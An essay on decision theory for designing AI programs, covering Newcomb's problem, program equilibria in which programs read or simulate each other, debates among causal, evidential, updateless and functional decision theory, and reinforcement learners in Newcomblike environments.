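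The last encoding treats the predictor's simulation as an earlier call to the same machine. At time 0 the predictor shows the machine the two boxes as a trial. If the machine takes only the opaque box, the predictor puts the million in it. At time 1 the machine sees exactly the same thing, and this time it keeps whatever it takes. Russell and Subramanian's original definitions can express this, because the machine's choice in the trial is an ordinary act that affects what the box contains.

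| Act in the trial | Act in the real choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |

If the machine's internal state resets after the trial, a deterministic program must do the same thing both times, and one-boxing is best. The machine is then like the absent-minded driver, except that randomizing doesn't help. A program that takes one box with probability r in each call earns r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000 on average, which is highest when r = 1.

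With one bit of lasting memory, the best program takes one box in the trial and both boxes afterwards, and collects $1,001,000. The predictor's forecast is then wrong, so this is no longer Newcomb's problem. To remain reliable, the predictor has to keep the program from distinguishing the trial from the real choice. Resetting the memory isn't enough if the program can read a clock.

Bounded optimality picks a best program in each of these encodings and doesn't say which of them describes a given predictor.

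### Responding to the policy or to the code

A predictor that simulates a program and looks only at the output treats two programs alike if they produce the same policy, but one that reads the code can tell them apart. In the first section's game with the $10 and $20 bills, one program ignored the coin and took the $20, and another looked up "$20" in a table. A predictor that reads code could pay a bonus only to programs that contain a table.

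A world responds only to policies if E_l and E_l′ are the same whenever Agent(l, M) = Agent(l′, M). Every policy then has a definite value, so the designer can look for the best feasible policy and install any program that produces it. If the world responds to code, the policy alone does not determine the value, because two programs that produce the same policy can have different values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky divides decision problems in a similar way. In an "action-determined" problem, such as chess, the outcome depends on the agent only through acts it has already performed. In a "decision-determined" problem, the outcome can also depend on what sort of choice the agent makes when it faces a decision, even if it has not yet made that choice. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined. A problem is neither kind if its outcome depends on how the agent arrives at its decision.

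Yudkowsky argues that no agent can outperform a causal agent on action-determined problems. On decision-determined problems, the best performer is an agent that works out what each type of choice earns and makes the one that earns the most.

His definition covers only decisions that the agent definitely faces. In counterfactual mugging, the agent is never asked for the $100 if the coin lands tails, so the problem isn't decision-determined, even though the agent's policy is the only thing about the agent that affects the payoff. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem doesn't fully qualify either. The predictor in that version leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the agent will choose by tossing a coin, so an agent that takes one box after a toss does worse than one that takes one box after thinking about it.

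A designer can do well in some worlds where UDT1.1 can't. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine a reliable predictor that rewards exactly the agents that follow the rule of always picking the act that comes first in the alphabet. A designer who knows about the predictor can install a program that follows this rule. UDT1.1 compares maps from inputs to outputs, but choosing a different map doesn't change the code the predictor has read. So a UDT1.1 agent could perform all the same acts as the alphabetical program and still get no reward.

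### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares use the alphabet example to answer the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. A causal theorist can say that one-boxers, like alphabetical agents, get rich because someone has designed a problem to suit them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor responds to the agent's decision procedure, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act it expects. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasoning.

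They admit that no decision theory does best in every problem. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows evidential decision theory, or to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So they limit their claim for FDT to "fair" problems, in which only behaviour affects the outcome and the agent's beliefs are accurate.

Critics can object that this restriction excludes, by definition, the cases in which FDT would lose. If the outcome depends only on behaviour, and the agent knows how, then no agent can do better than one that selects the behaviour with the best outcome. FDT selects behaviour this way, so its success in fair problems may follow from the definition of "fair". A causal theorist could equally define fair problems as the action-determined ones, where causal theory can't lose.

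The two restrictions aren't equally severe, however. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, so a guarantee that covers all decision-determined problems is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares also defend their restriction on the grounds that an agent can choose what it does, even if it may not be able to choose which decision procedure it runs.

This defence doesn't work for a designer, who chooses the decision procedure. A predictor that pays alphabetical programs is then part of the environment, like a deadline, and a program that misses the payment scores lower. Bounded optimality therefore has no fairness condition. If the designer thinks such predictors are rare, they will have little weight in the average score.

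"Fair" also lacks a precise definition, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. They describe a game that punishes any player who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. Carl, their causal agent, can win by choosing a different action, but Fiona always loses because her copy does whatever she does. The game seems unfair to Fiona, even though the outcome depends only on the player's action and the copy's.

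Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result with Carl's result in a game that contains a copy of Carl. But they don't know a general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another. They report being unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. Until someone defines fairness independently of the theories, it will be hard to say whether a proposed counterexample is fair.

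### Programs that read each other

A predictor may be a program that another designer has chosen. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who each submit a program to a computer, where every program can read the text of all the others before it outputs an act. Tennenholtz takes the idea from John von Neumann, who explained that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

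Take the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 2 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. Suppose both players submit this program:

- If the other program's text is identical to this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and both players get 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz defines as a "program equilibrium", a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

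Tennenholtz extends the method to any finite game. All players submit the same text, which tells each player what to do if the texts match. If one player's text differs, the others punish that player with the strategies that most limit what it can earn, so it can secure at most its minimax payoff. Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that some combination of strategies produces and that give every player at least its minimax payoff. Game theorists call results like this "folk theorems" and usually prove them for repeated games.

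Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. Another equilibrium is a pair of programs that, if their texts match, have player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate half the time. Player 1 then averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the minimax payoff, and player 2 averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Player 1 gets a bad deal but can't improve on it by submitting another program. A designer can't tell which program is best without knowing or assuming what the other designers will submit.

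If the programs can't read each other, designers may have no reason to build cooperators. In a comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a commenter imagines that Omega asks two people to design one AI each. The AIs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's source code, and each designer receives their own AI's score. The commenter thinks people who would defect in such a game themselves should program their AIs to defect, even if this means adding an exception to an updateless algorithm.

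Tennenholtz's cooperating program cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if someone from a different community writes a slightly different version, the two versions will defect against each other. One extra space could be enough. The equilibrium is therefore of little use to two designers who can't agree on an exact text beforehand.

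Other researchers have tried to make the programs less sensitive to wording. One proposal is a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other. But Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about an opponent's output may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is, for example, a large neural network.

### Running the other program

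Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that runs its opponent instead of comparing texts:

- With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
- Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program, and do what the opponent does in the simulation.

Without the first instruction, two copies of the program would simulate each other forever. With it, each simulation has a probability ε of being the last. If ε is 0.05, there are 19 nested simulations on average. The innermost simulation cooperates, the program that called it copies that move, and so on, until both real programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

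Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability c. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. With the payoffs above, the opponent earns on average

1 + 2 × [ε + (1 − ε)c] − c = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

If ε is below one half, the opponent's expected payoff increases with c, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. When ε is 0.05, the opponent gets 1.1 on average by always defecting and 2 by always cooperating.

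Playing against this program is much like Newcomb's problem. Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating whatever the program does, just as taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. But the program's cooperation is worth 2 to the opponent, and it depends on what the opponent does in a simulation. Unlike the program with a memory in the trial-run encoding, the opponent can't reliably cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the game, because it receives the same inputs in both.

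Oesterheld's program responds the same way to any two programs that cooperate with it equally often, even if their text differs. Two designers can therefore each write their own version of it and still cooperate.

### Three or more players

Oesterheld's method may never finish when a program has to simulate two opponents, because each simulation starts two more with probability 1 − ε. Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is below one half, the process stops with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). When ε is 0.05, the chance of stopping is about 5%.

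Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough for a program, but not if it has to know who defected first. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector alone 8. Player 1 can do nothing, or transfer 3 from either of the others to the remaining one. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and finds that it defects. Player 1 doesn't know whether to punish player 2 or player 3, since player 2 may have defected only because it had simulated player 3 and found that player 3 defected.

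Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a "time step" before it simulates anything. The time step is the count of numbers in a random sequence before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, with the beginning of the sequence cut off, so that similar programs will be at earlier time steps. The simulations can't nest more deeply than the original count, so they stop. They also give the program a history of simulated moves, which shows which program defected first. A simulated program has no access to the number of time steps after its own, so it can't detect that it is in a simulation.

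The payoffs these programs can sustain depend on whether they all read the same random sequence. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that do. Such programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could achieve by coordinating their acts, provided each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff.

If each program has its own random sequence, the theorem still holds in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act. The example with players 2 and 3 is such a game. A player who defects gains 5 but, if the others detect it, loses 3 to player 1's punishment and 3 more when the other player defects in response. The expected loss exceeds the gain if ε is below 1/6.

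The theorem fails in general, as Cooper and colleagues show with a game about three pirates who have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, but this stops a defector only if two pirates hire one, in which case all three get 9.

Suppose the programs always cooperate with each other, and pirate 1 switches to a program that defects with probability 3/4. Pirate 1 can arrange the defection so that each of the other programs detects it with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16. Otherwise there is at most one lawyer, who has no effect. Pirate 1 then averages

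9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. With a shared random sequence the other two could detect the defection together and hire their lawyers together.

Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that only run each other can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates, as long as the programs don't refuse to halt as a punishment. Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can sustain it, because when one pirate's text differs, both of the other pirates can see the difference at the same time. Programs that read code are more fragile than programs that run it, but they can support some agreements that running can't.

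### What limits on the predictor change

All these constructions depend on how much the predictor can compute. A predictor that runs a program will never finish if the program never stops. Tennenholtz avoids this by allowing only programs without loops. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows programs of any kind but multiplies a player's payoff by a factor δ, slightly below 1, for every step of computation. If δ is 0.999, a program that takes 100 steps keeps about 90% of its payoff, and a program that never stops gets nothing. Delay therefore lowers a program's payoff, as in bounded optimality, but here programs can also read each other.

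Russell and Subramanian's machines avoid the problem in a different way, because they produce an act at every time step, even if it is only the null act. A predictor can therefore always find out what a program will do by a given deadline, if its machine is fast enough to run the program that far before the forecast is due. Two programs can't do this to each other, because each would have to finish its simulation before the other did.

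Suppose Newcomb's predictor can run a program for only 1,000 steps. The best program then depends on what the predictor does by default if the program hasn't finished. If it leaves the opaque box empty, a program that takes 2,000 steps to decide on one box earns nothing, and the designer should install a faster one-boxer. If it fills the opaque box, the best program runs for 1,000 steps without deciding and then takes both boxes, for $1,001,000.

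It also matters how often the predictor can run the program. In a game that Cooper and colleagues describe, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 2's program returns the money with probability c. If player 1's program simulates it once, and sends the money only if the simulation returns it, player 2 earns on average

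c × [2c + 6(1 − c)] = c(6 − 4c).

If player 1's program runs one simulation of player 2 and sends the money only if the simulation returns it, player 2 earns $2 by always returning the money but an average of $2.25 by returning it three quarters of the time. If the program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return it, player 2 earns an average of c²(6 − 4c), where c is the probability that player 2 returns the money. This is highest at c = 1, so player 2 does best by always returning it.

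By Rice's theorem, no predictor can determine for every program whether its output depends on its private random numbers. Cooper and colleagues' programs instead check whether the other program has looked at those numbers, which is a stricter test but one they can carry out. Simulating a program at many time steps can also take very long. For small ε, the expected running time of their programs is infinite unless they save and reuse earlier results, even though they stop with probability 1.

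A limited predictor also makes mistakes, which hardly matter in Newcomb's problem but can matter in blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of blackmail, paying costs $1,000 and refusing a demand costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e, a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average and is slightly better. At 1%, it costs $10,000, so the designer should install a program that pays.

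## Does the designer's model already contain the answer?

To compare programs for a world with a predictor, a designer has to say what the predictor would have done if the program had been different. In Newcomb's problem, the choice among the three encodings determined which program came out best. But causal, evidential and functional theorists disagree about which encoding is right. They can agree about how accurate the predictor is and what the boxes may hold, but they disagree about whether to suppose, when comparing the two choices, that the contents of the opaque box would have been different. A decision theory should answer that question, so a designer who writes the answer into the model seems to make the theory unnecessary.

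UDT is open to the same objection, because somebody has to write its world programs or give the agent a way to find them.

### Drescher's objection

Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, raised this objection in February 2010 in the discussion of his LessWrong post "A problem with Timeless Decision Theory". Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a forerunner of functional decision theory. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) summarizes TDT as the rule that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it implements, including the output of every copy and simulation of that computation. To follow this rule, the agent needs a test for which other computations depend on its own.

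Drescher had found a case in which the test goes wrong. The agent can see $1,000 in a small box and $1,000,000 in a large one. Omega put the million there because exactly one of these statements is true:

- the agent would take only the large box if it saw the million in it;
- a certain digit of π is 0.

If the agent now supposes that it takes both boxes, it can infer that the digit of π is 0. The digit therefore depends on the agent's choice by TDT's test. An agent that badly wants the digit to be 0 will take both boxes, even though it cannot affect the digit.

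Dai answered with a world program for UDT in which the digit is 0 with probability 0.1 and the agent values a 0 at $1 billion. An agent whose policy is to take both boxes when it sees the million will see it only if the digit is 0, so it earns 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 on average. An agent whose policy is to take only the large box when it sees the million will see it only if the digit is not 0. Otherwise the large box is empty and the agent takes the $1,000, so it earns 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100 on average. The $1 billion adds the same amount to both averages, so it doesn't affect the choice, and UDT takes one box.

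Drescher found this elegant but thought the crucial step was in the rules for writing the world program. Dai's program calls the agent's algorithm, S, both where Omega makes its prediction and where the agent chooses, and Drescher asked what justified this. Someone else could write a world program in which Omega runs a fixed program, S₁, that happens to be identical to S, and could add a second world program in which Omega runs a fixed program, S₂, that gives the opposite output. The table applies his idea to the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

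| What the predictor runs | Payoff if S takes one box | Payoff if S takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| S itself | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| S₁, which takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| S₂, which takes both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

If S actually takes one box, the top two rows describe the same events. They differ only about what would have happened if S had taken both boxes, and a causal theorist accepts the answer in the second row.

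One commenter replied that the world program is part of the problem description, and that Dai had simply translated the English faithfully. If two translations give different payoffs for some output of S, the commenter argued, the problem is underspecified. Drescher answered that the description already specifies every physical fact and leaves open only the consequences of a choice the agent doesn't make. He thought finding those consequences was the main job of a decision theory.

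The commenter then objected to the alternative program itself. If S has to equal S₁, and S₁ is fixed, the agent isn't choosing anything. If S can differ from S₁, Omega has simulated somebody else. This is a good argument for the top row if "choosing" means choosing what S outputs wherever it runs. But a causal theorist takes it to mean choosing what one physical agent does after the simulation has finished. The argument therefore assumes the view of choice that Drescher wanted the theory to justify.

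Dai replied that a real UDT agent would care about all possible world programs, rather than receive a single one from an author, and would work out which of them call S with its present inputs, including its memory of what Omega told it. This moves the task from the author to the agent, which still has to recognize that some physical process in Omega's laboratory counts as a run of S. As Drescher had pointed out, that process might use a different algorithm or give matching answers on only some inputs.

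A reader of *Towards a New Decision Theory* also tried to specify the dependence. In this reader's version, the world program marks each place where the predictor consults an "oracle" that always returns the agent's future output. The agent tries each possible output in those places and picks the one that earns the most, so it one-boxes. A critic in the same discussion objected that someone who formalizes a problem this way may be solving most of it, and asked how an AI that met Omega in real life would know to use such a model.

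Causal decision theory has the same gap. A contributor to *What Program Are You*, a LessWrong discussion, complains that everything interesting in an academic book on causal theory depends on counterfactual probabilities that are simply given, "as manna from heaven". Newer work can also leave whoever states the problem to specify the dependence. Demski's *Understanding Trust* presents a formalism for self-modifying agents that doesn't treat time or causality explicitly. If a modification affects only the agent's future, the problem description has to include that fact.

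### Is the mathematical intuition a stipulation?

UDT relies on M, the mathematical intuition, to find dependences. Vladimir Nesov complained in 2009 that UDT in general was "a rather vacuous statement". He argued that an agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance is consistent almost by definition, and that the theory includes little about how to choose the strategy. Another participant defended Dai's version, arguing that each run of the algorithm finds the right output for itself, without anyone choosing the strategy from a privileged position. But each run can do so only with a working M. Dai later acknowledged that M was a black box in his formulation and that the agent does not optimize how M reasons.

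Nesov also accused McAllister of cheating when he wrote an M that lets UDT1 win the game of the two copies.

McAllister tried to show that he didn't need to know the answer beforehand. He proposed three conditions:

- M is certain about which history would follow each output.
- M is right about the result of the output that the agent actually returns.
- M is also right about the output that the agent doesn't return, in the sense that if someone interfered and changed the output on one input, the history M predicts would occur.

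He checked every possible case for this game and found that two choices of M meet the conditions, one for each way of assigning different letters to the copies. Both win, so the builder needs only a rule for breaking ties.

Nesov objected that M should be a general algorithm that estimates what would follow from an output by analyzing the world program, and that the criteria for a good M shouldn't be specific to one game. He also saw no reason for M to be certain, since nothing in this problem lets the agent infer which letter the other copy will choose. McAllister himself expected his third condition to need a subtler replacement in other problems.

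That condition also includes a rule about dependence, because it changes the algorithm's output on one input and leaves its output on the other unchanged. The rule is harmless in this game, but Drescher wanted a decision theory to justify rules of this sort.

### Four ways to score a program

Once a predictor may be present, a designer who uses bounded optimality can weight the environments for a program l in at least four ways:

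- **Fixed weights, p(E).** The designer uses the same probabilities for every program. This is Russell and Subramanian's original formula.
- **Conditional weights, p(E | l).** The designer asks how likely each environment is, given the news that the designer installs l. This is evidential decision theory, applied to the act of installing a program.
- **Weights after an intervention, p(E | do(l)).** The designer imagines reaching in and installing l, without changing anything that isn't an effect of the installation. This is causal decision theory, applied to the same act.
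- **Weights from a logical counterfactual.** The designer supposes that their own reasoning has l as its output, and also changes whatever else depends on that reasoning, such as a predictor's simulation of it. This is functional decision theory one level up.

The formula for the average and the set of programs are the same in all four cases, so a designer can choose a program instead of an act without choosing between the theories. The designer still needs one of the theories, or an equivalent, to get the weights.

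Conditional weights can mislead a designer even when there is no predictor. Suppose half of all warehouses are in dangerous districts. A security program cuts the yearly risk of a break-in from 10% to 6% in those districts, and from 2% to 1% in safe ones. But 80% of the owners who install it are in dangerous districts, compared with 20% of those who don't. The risk is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5% among warehouses with the program and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% among those without it. Conditional weights therefore favor not installing the program, although it reduces the risk in both kinds of district. An intervention doesn't change the district, so a designer who doesn't know the district gives each kind a weight of one half for both options. The risk is then 3.5% with the program and 6% without it, so the designer installs it.

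An evidential theorist can reply that most designers know which district they are in and that, given this knowledge, installing the program is good news. This reply depends on how much designers know about themselves. Drescher raised a similar doubt about the smoking lesion, arguing that if the harmful gene merely strengthens a desire to smoke that everyone has, people who notice their own desire may still be unable to tell whether they have the gene.

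Logical counterfactuals are meant to give the attractive answer in both kinds of case. Yudkowsky writes in *Timeless Decision Theory* that TDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and agrees with causal decision theory in Solomon's problem, which has the same structure as the smoking lesion. TDT adds uncertain computations to a causal network and represents the decision-maker as one of them. But someone has to decide which parts of the world share a computation, and Drescher made his objection to TDT before he made it to UDT. He wrote that if the theory stipulates that changing one copy's output changes the others', it may be postulating the favoured answer to Newcomb's problem.

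The disagreement persists in current machine learning research. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), neither causal nor evidential decision theory accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

### Prediction before and after installation

How much the choice of weights matters depends on when the predictor makes its forecast and what it examines. Suppose it is right 99% of the time about whichever program the designer installs. It might read the installed program and then fill the box. Or it might have studied the designer last year and filled the box based on a forecast of which program the designer would install, without ever looking at the program. In the table, the logical counterfactual assumes that last year's forecast came from a simulation of the designer's reasoning.

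| Weights | Predictor reads the installed program | Predictor forecast the designer's choice last year |
|---|---|---|
| p(E) | Two-boxing program, by $1,000 | Two-boxing program, by $1,000 |
| p(E \| l) | One-boxing program, by $979,000 | One-boxing program, by $979,000 |
| p(E \| do(l)) | One-boxing program, by $979,000 | Two-boxing program, by $1,000 |
| Logical counterfactual | One-boxing program, by $979,000 | One-boxing program, by $979,000 |

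The objection is much weaker if the predictor reads the program. Installing the program then causes the forecast, and an engineer can discover this by studying how the predictor works. All three decision theories then recommend the one-boxing program. Only the fixed weights are wrong, because they leave out an effect of installing the program.

If the forecast was made before the designer chose a program, the designer is in the same position as an agent facing Newcomb's boxes. The money is already there or it isn't, so a causal designer installs the two-boxing program to get the extra $1,000. Designers who follow causal theory will mostly find the opaque box empty, and they can defend themselves with Lewis's reply to the one-boxers' taunt.

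Moving the choice back again, to whoever trained the designer, works if the trainer acts before the forecast, but the predictor could have gathered its evidence even earlier. Drescher used a case like this against a theory of Fisher's that evaluates an agent's dispositions at a "critical point". He argued that if the predictor recorded the state of the world before the agent was born, the critical point comes too late to affect the prediction, yet agents who choose one box can still expect to do better.

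### Dai's exceptionless theory

Dai came close to bounded optimality's point of view in the discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He had been thinking about the game in which two people design AIs to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden source code. The designers may have to add an exception to make their AIs defect. Dai disliked exceptions and looked for an algorithm that would never need one.

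His proposal, which he called "exceptionless" decision theory or XDT, tells an AI to do what its creator would have wanted. Suppose the creator had unlimited time and computing power, and wrote a table listing the best output for every input the AI might receive. When the AI receives an input, it works out which output the creator would have listed and returns it. It works this out from the creator's prior, utility function, memories and decision theory as they were at the time of coding.

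The table is a policy, and the creator chooses it ex ante. An XDT agent pays Omega in counterfactual mugging if Omega makes its prediction after the creator has written the code, because the creator would have wanted a table that has the agent pay. The agent does this without having its own rule about logical dependence.

One reader asked what would happen if Omega had made its prediction before the creator started coding. A creator who follows causal decision theory would reason that the code can't affect a finished prediction, so an entry that hands over $100 can only lose money. Dai agreed that the AI would then refuse to pay. XDT therefore gives the designer's answer in both cases, whatever theory the designer holds.

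Dai conjectured that an XDT agent whose creator follows TDT is equivalent to a TDT agent. If the creator follows causal decision theory, the AI isn't equivalent to a TDT agent, but it doesn't want to change its own decision theory. According to Dai, this AI takes one box in Newcomb's problem only if the prediction is made after the AI is coded, and it defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Yudkowsky described a causal agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m. The new version will one-box if the predictor examined its code after 7 a.m. and two-box if the predictor examined the old code at 6:59, even if the predictor was equally accurate at both times. He thought it was common sense to drop this distinction, but acknowledged that nothing in causal decision theory gives the agent a reason to. To the agent, the distinction isn't arbitrary, because its rewrite has no effects before 7 a.m.

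### Two designers in a Prisoner's Dilemma

The two designers also disagree about weights in Dai's game. The payoffs are the same as before: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one AI defects. A designer who treats the other AI as fixed gains 1 by installing a defector. A designer who supposes that the other designer reasons the same way compares 2 from mutual cooperation with 1 from mutual defection, and installs a cooperator.

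Dai argued for holding the other AI fixed. The AIs can't prove to each other what code they run, so a player who secretly installs a defector gets the same treatment as everyone else. Suppose a share f of all AIs follow TDT, the others always defect, and nobody can tell them apart. If the TDT agents all cooperate, each earns 2f on average, and if they all defect, each earns 1, so cooperating is better for them as a group when f is above one half. But when they cooperate, an AI that always defects earns 3f + (1 − f) = 1 + 2f on average, which is 1 more than a cooperator earns. Dai reached the same conclusion in general terms and asked how building a defector could be the wrong decision if those who build defectors win. He also granted that a world full of such AIs would do worse than a world full of TDT agents.

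Yudkowsky replied that holding the other player's choice fixed is like holding the contents of Newcomb's boxes fixed, and that it "presumes the answer". He added that Dai was already relying on a logical link between designers, because whenever Dai predicted that skilled designers would build defectors, he was assuming that they would reason as he did. Dai answered that Yudkowsky was using TDT's reasoning for an agent that had not yet adopted it.

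Both complaints seem fair. Each man judged installing a program by the same theory he would have used to judge an act, and neither could use the result to persuade the other. It is a further question how strongly the choices of real designers are linked. Two people working on similar projects are not copies of each other, and Dai proposed that an AI should estimate how many designers think like its creator before it decides whether to cooperate. He also wondered whether anyone could make sense of such problems without a formal theory of logical correlation.

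### Testing programs in the real world

The best reply to the objection is that a designer doesn't need to model the dependence. The designer can install each program in turn and record how much it earns. If a reliable predictor reads the installed programs, one-boxing programs will earn far more in these trials than two-boxing programs. The designer can then keep a one-boxing program without asking what the predictor would have done if the program had been different.

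Researchers have studied this kind of selection in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding what it does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier results on learners that assign values to whole policies. Such learners settle on the policy, among those they consider, with the highest evidential expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem is one-boxing.

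Most standard learners assign values to acts, however, and Bell and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong. They define a "Newcomblike decision process", in which the next state and the reward can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its act. Here a policy gives the probability of each act in each state. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability x finds the opaque box full with probability x. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. One-boxing then earns 10x on average and two-boxing earns 10x + 5, so the policy as a whole earns

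x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average when it takes one box | Average when it takes both | Average of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But a learner that compares its two acts finds at every stage that taking both boxes earns 5 more, so it takes both boxes more and more often, and its income falls towards 5.

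Bell and colleagues prove that such learners can converge only to "ratifiable" policies, those in which every act taken is the best act for an agent that follows the policy. The result holds if the learner keeps trying all the acts, its estimates become accurate, and it increasingly takes the act that looks best. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem. A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes are equally good. It could keep one-boxing forever, because it would never find out that taking both boxes pays more.

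The result depends on what the predictor responds to. Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary one for reinforcement learning if the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. A standard learner can learn to take one box, since that act is followed by more money. Similarly, in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), unmodified learners settled on the acts with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The experimenters concluded that their choice of what to reward, and how, had the most influence on what the agents learned.

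Some learners never settle. In "Death in Damascus", Death has predicted the agent's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find them. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability. A common kind of learner takes the act that looks best, except in a small and shrinking share of trials, when it acts at random. It never mixes the cities equally, so it can't converge. Another kind, called "softmax", chooses better-looking acts more often and becomes less random over time. In simulations of a version with unequal payoffs, it reliably found the best mixture if its randomness fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts and a single ratifiable policy, and prove that softmax learners almost surely don't converge in it. When these learners get near that policy, further learning tends to move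 them away from it.

Bell and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example shows why the designer should score whole programs. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. An agent that always plays rock therefore draws every game and scores 0. No policy can do better, because wins and losses are equally likely and a loss subtracts more than a win adds. But a learner that compares acts switches to paper, because paper would beat the opponent's rock. The opponent then switches to paper too, and scissors looks better. In the five simulations plotted for one type of learner, the agents cycle between the moves, and the cycles get longer. Bell and colleagues believe that this continues indefinitely but have not proved it. A designer who installs "always play rock" and leaves it alone long enough would see that it averages 0.

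These failures are a reason to choose programs rather than acts. Testing whole programs avoids them, provided the world responds during the test as it will afterwards. Bell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day, and careful driving reduces accidents while making journeys slightly longer. If a company then deploys thousands of cars that are always careful, other drivers learn that they can cut these cars off. Journeys become longer still, and some of the safety benefit disappears. To measure how well the careful program performs, the company would have to run it until other drivers had learned what to expect.

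A designer who scores programs by estimating the expected utility of what they did brings a decision theory back into the trial. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximize its score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of what the agent did. The agent's behavior then depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses in the calculation. Only rewards that come from the actual outcome, such as the money in the box, avoid this second decision theory.

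Even with real money, the designer has to decide how to assign programs to trials. Suppose 200 designers take part, and the predictor fills the boxes after forecasting which program each will install. If the designers choose for themselves and the forecasts are 99% accurate, those who install one-boxers average $990,000 and those who install two-boxers average $11,000. If each designer must instead toss a fair coin to choose the program, the predictor can't forecast the result. If it then fills half the boxes, one-boxing programs average $500,000 and two-boxing programs $501,000.

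An evidential designer will rely on the results of free choice. A causal designer will prefer the results from coin tosses, because they measure the effect of installing a program, and will treat the other results like the break-in figures from warehouses whose owners decided for themselves. If the predictor read the programs after installation, both experiments would favour one-boxing by the same amount, and the two designers would agree. When the forecast comes before installation, neither experiment is enough for a functional theorist, who also needs to know whether the predictor reproduced the designers' reasoning or relied on something else they had in common, such as where they trained.

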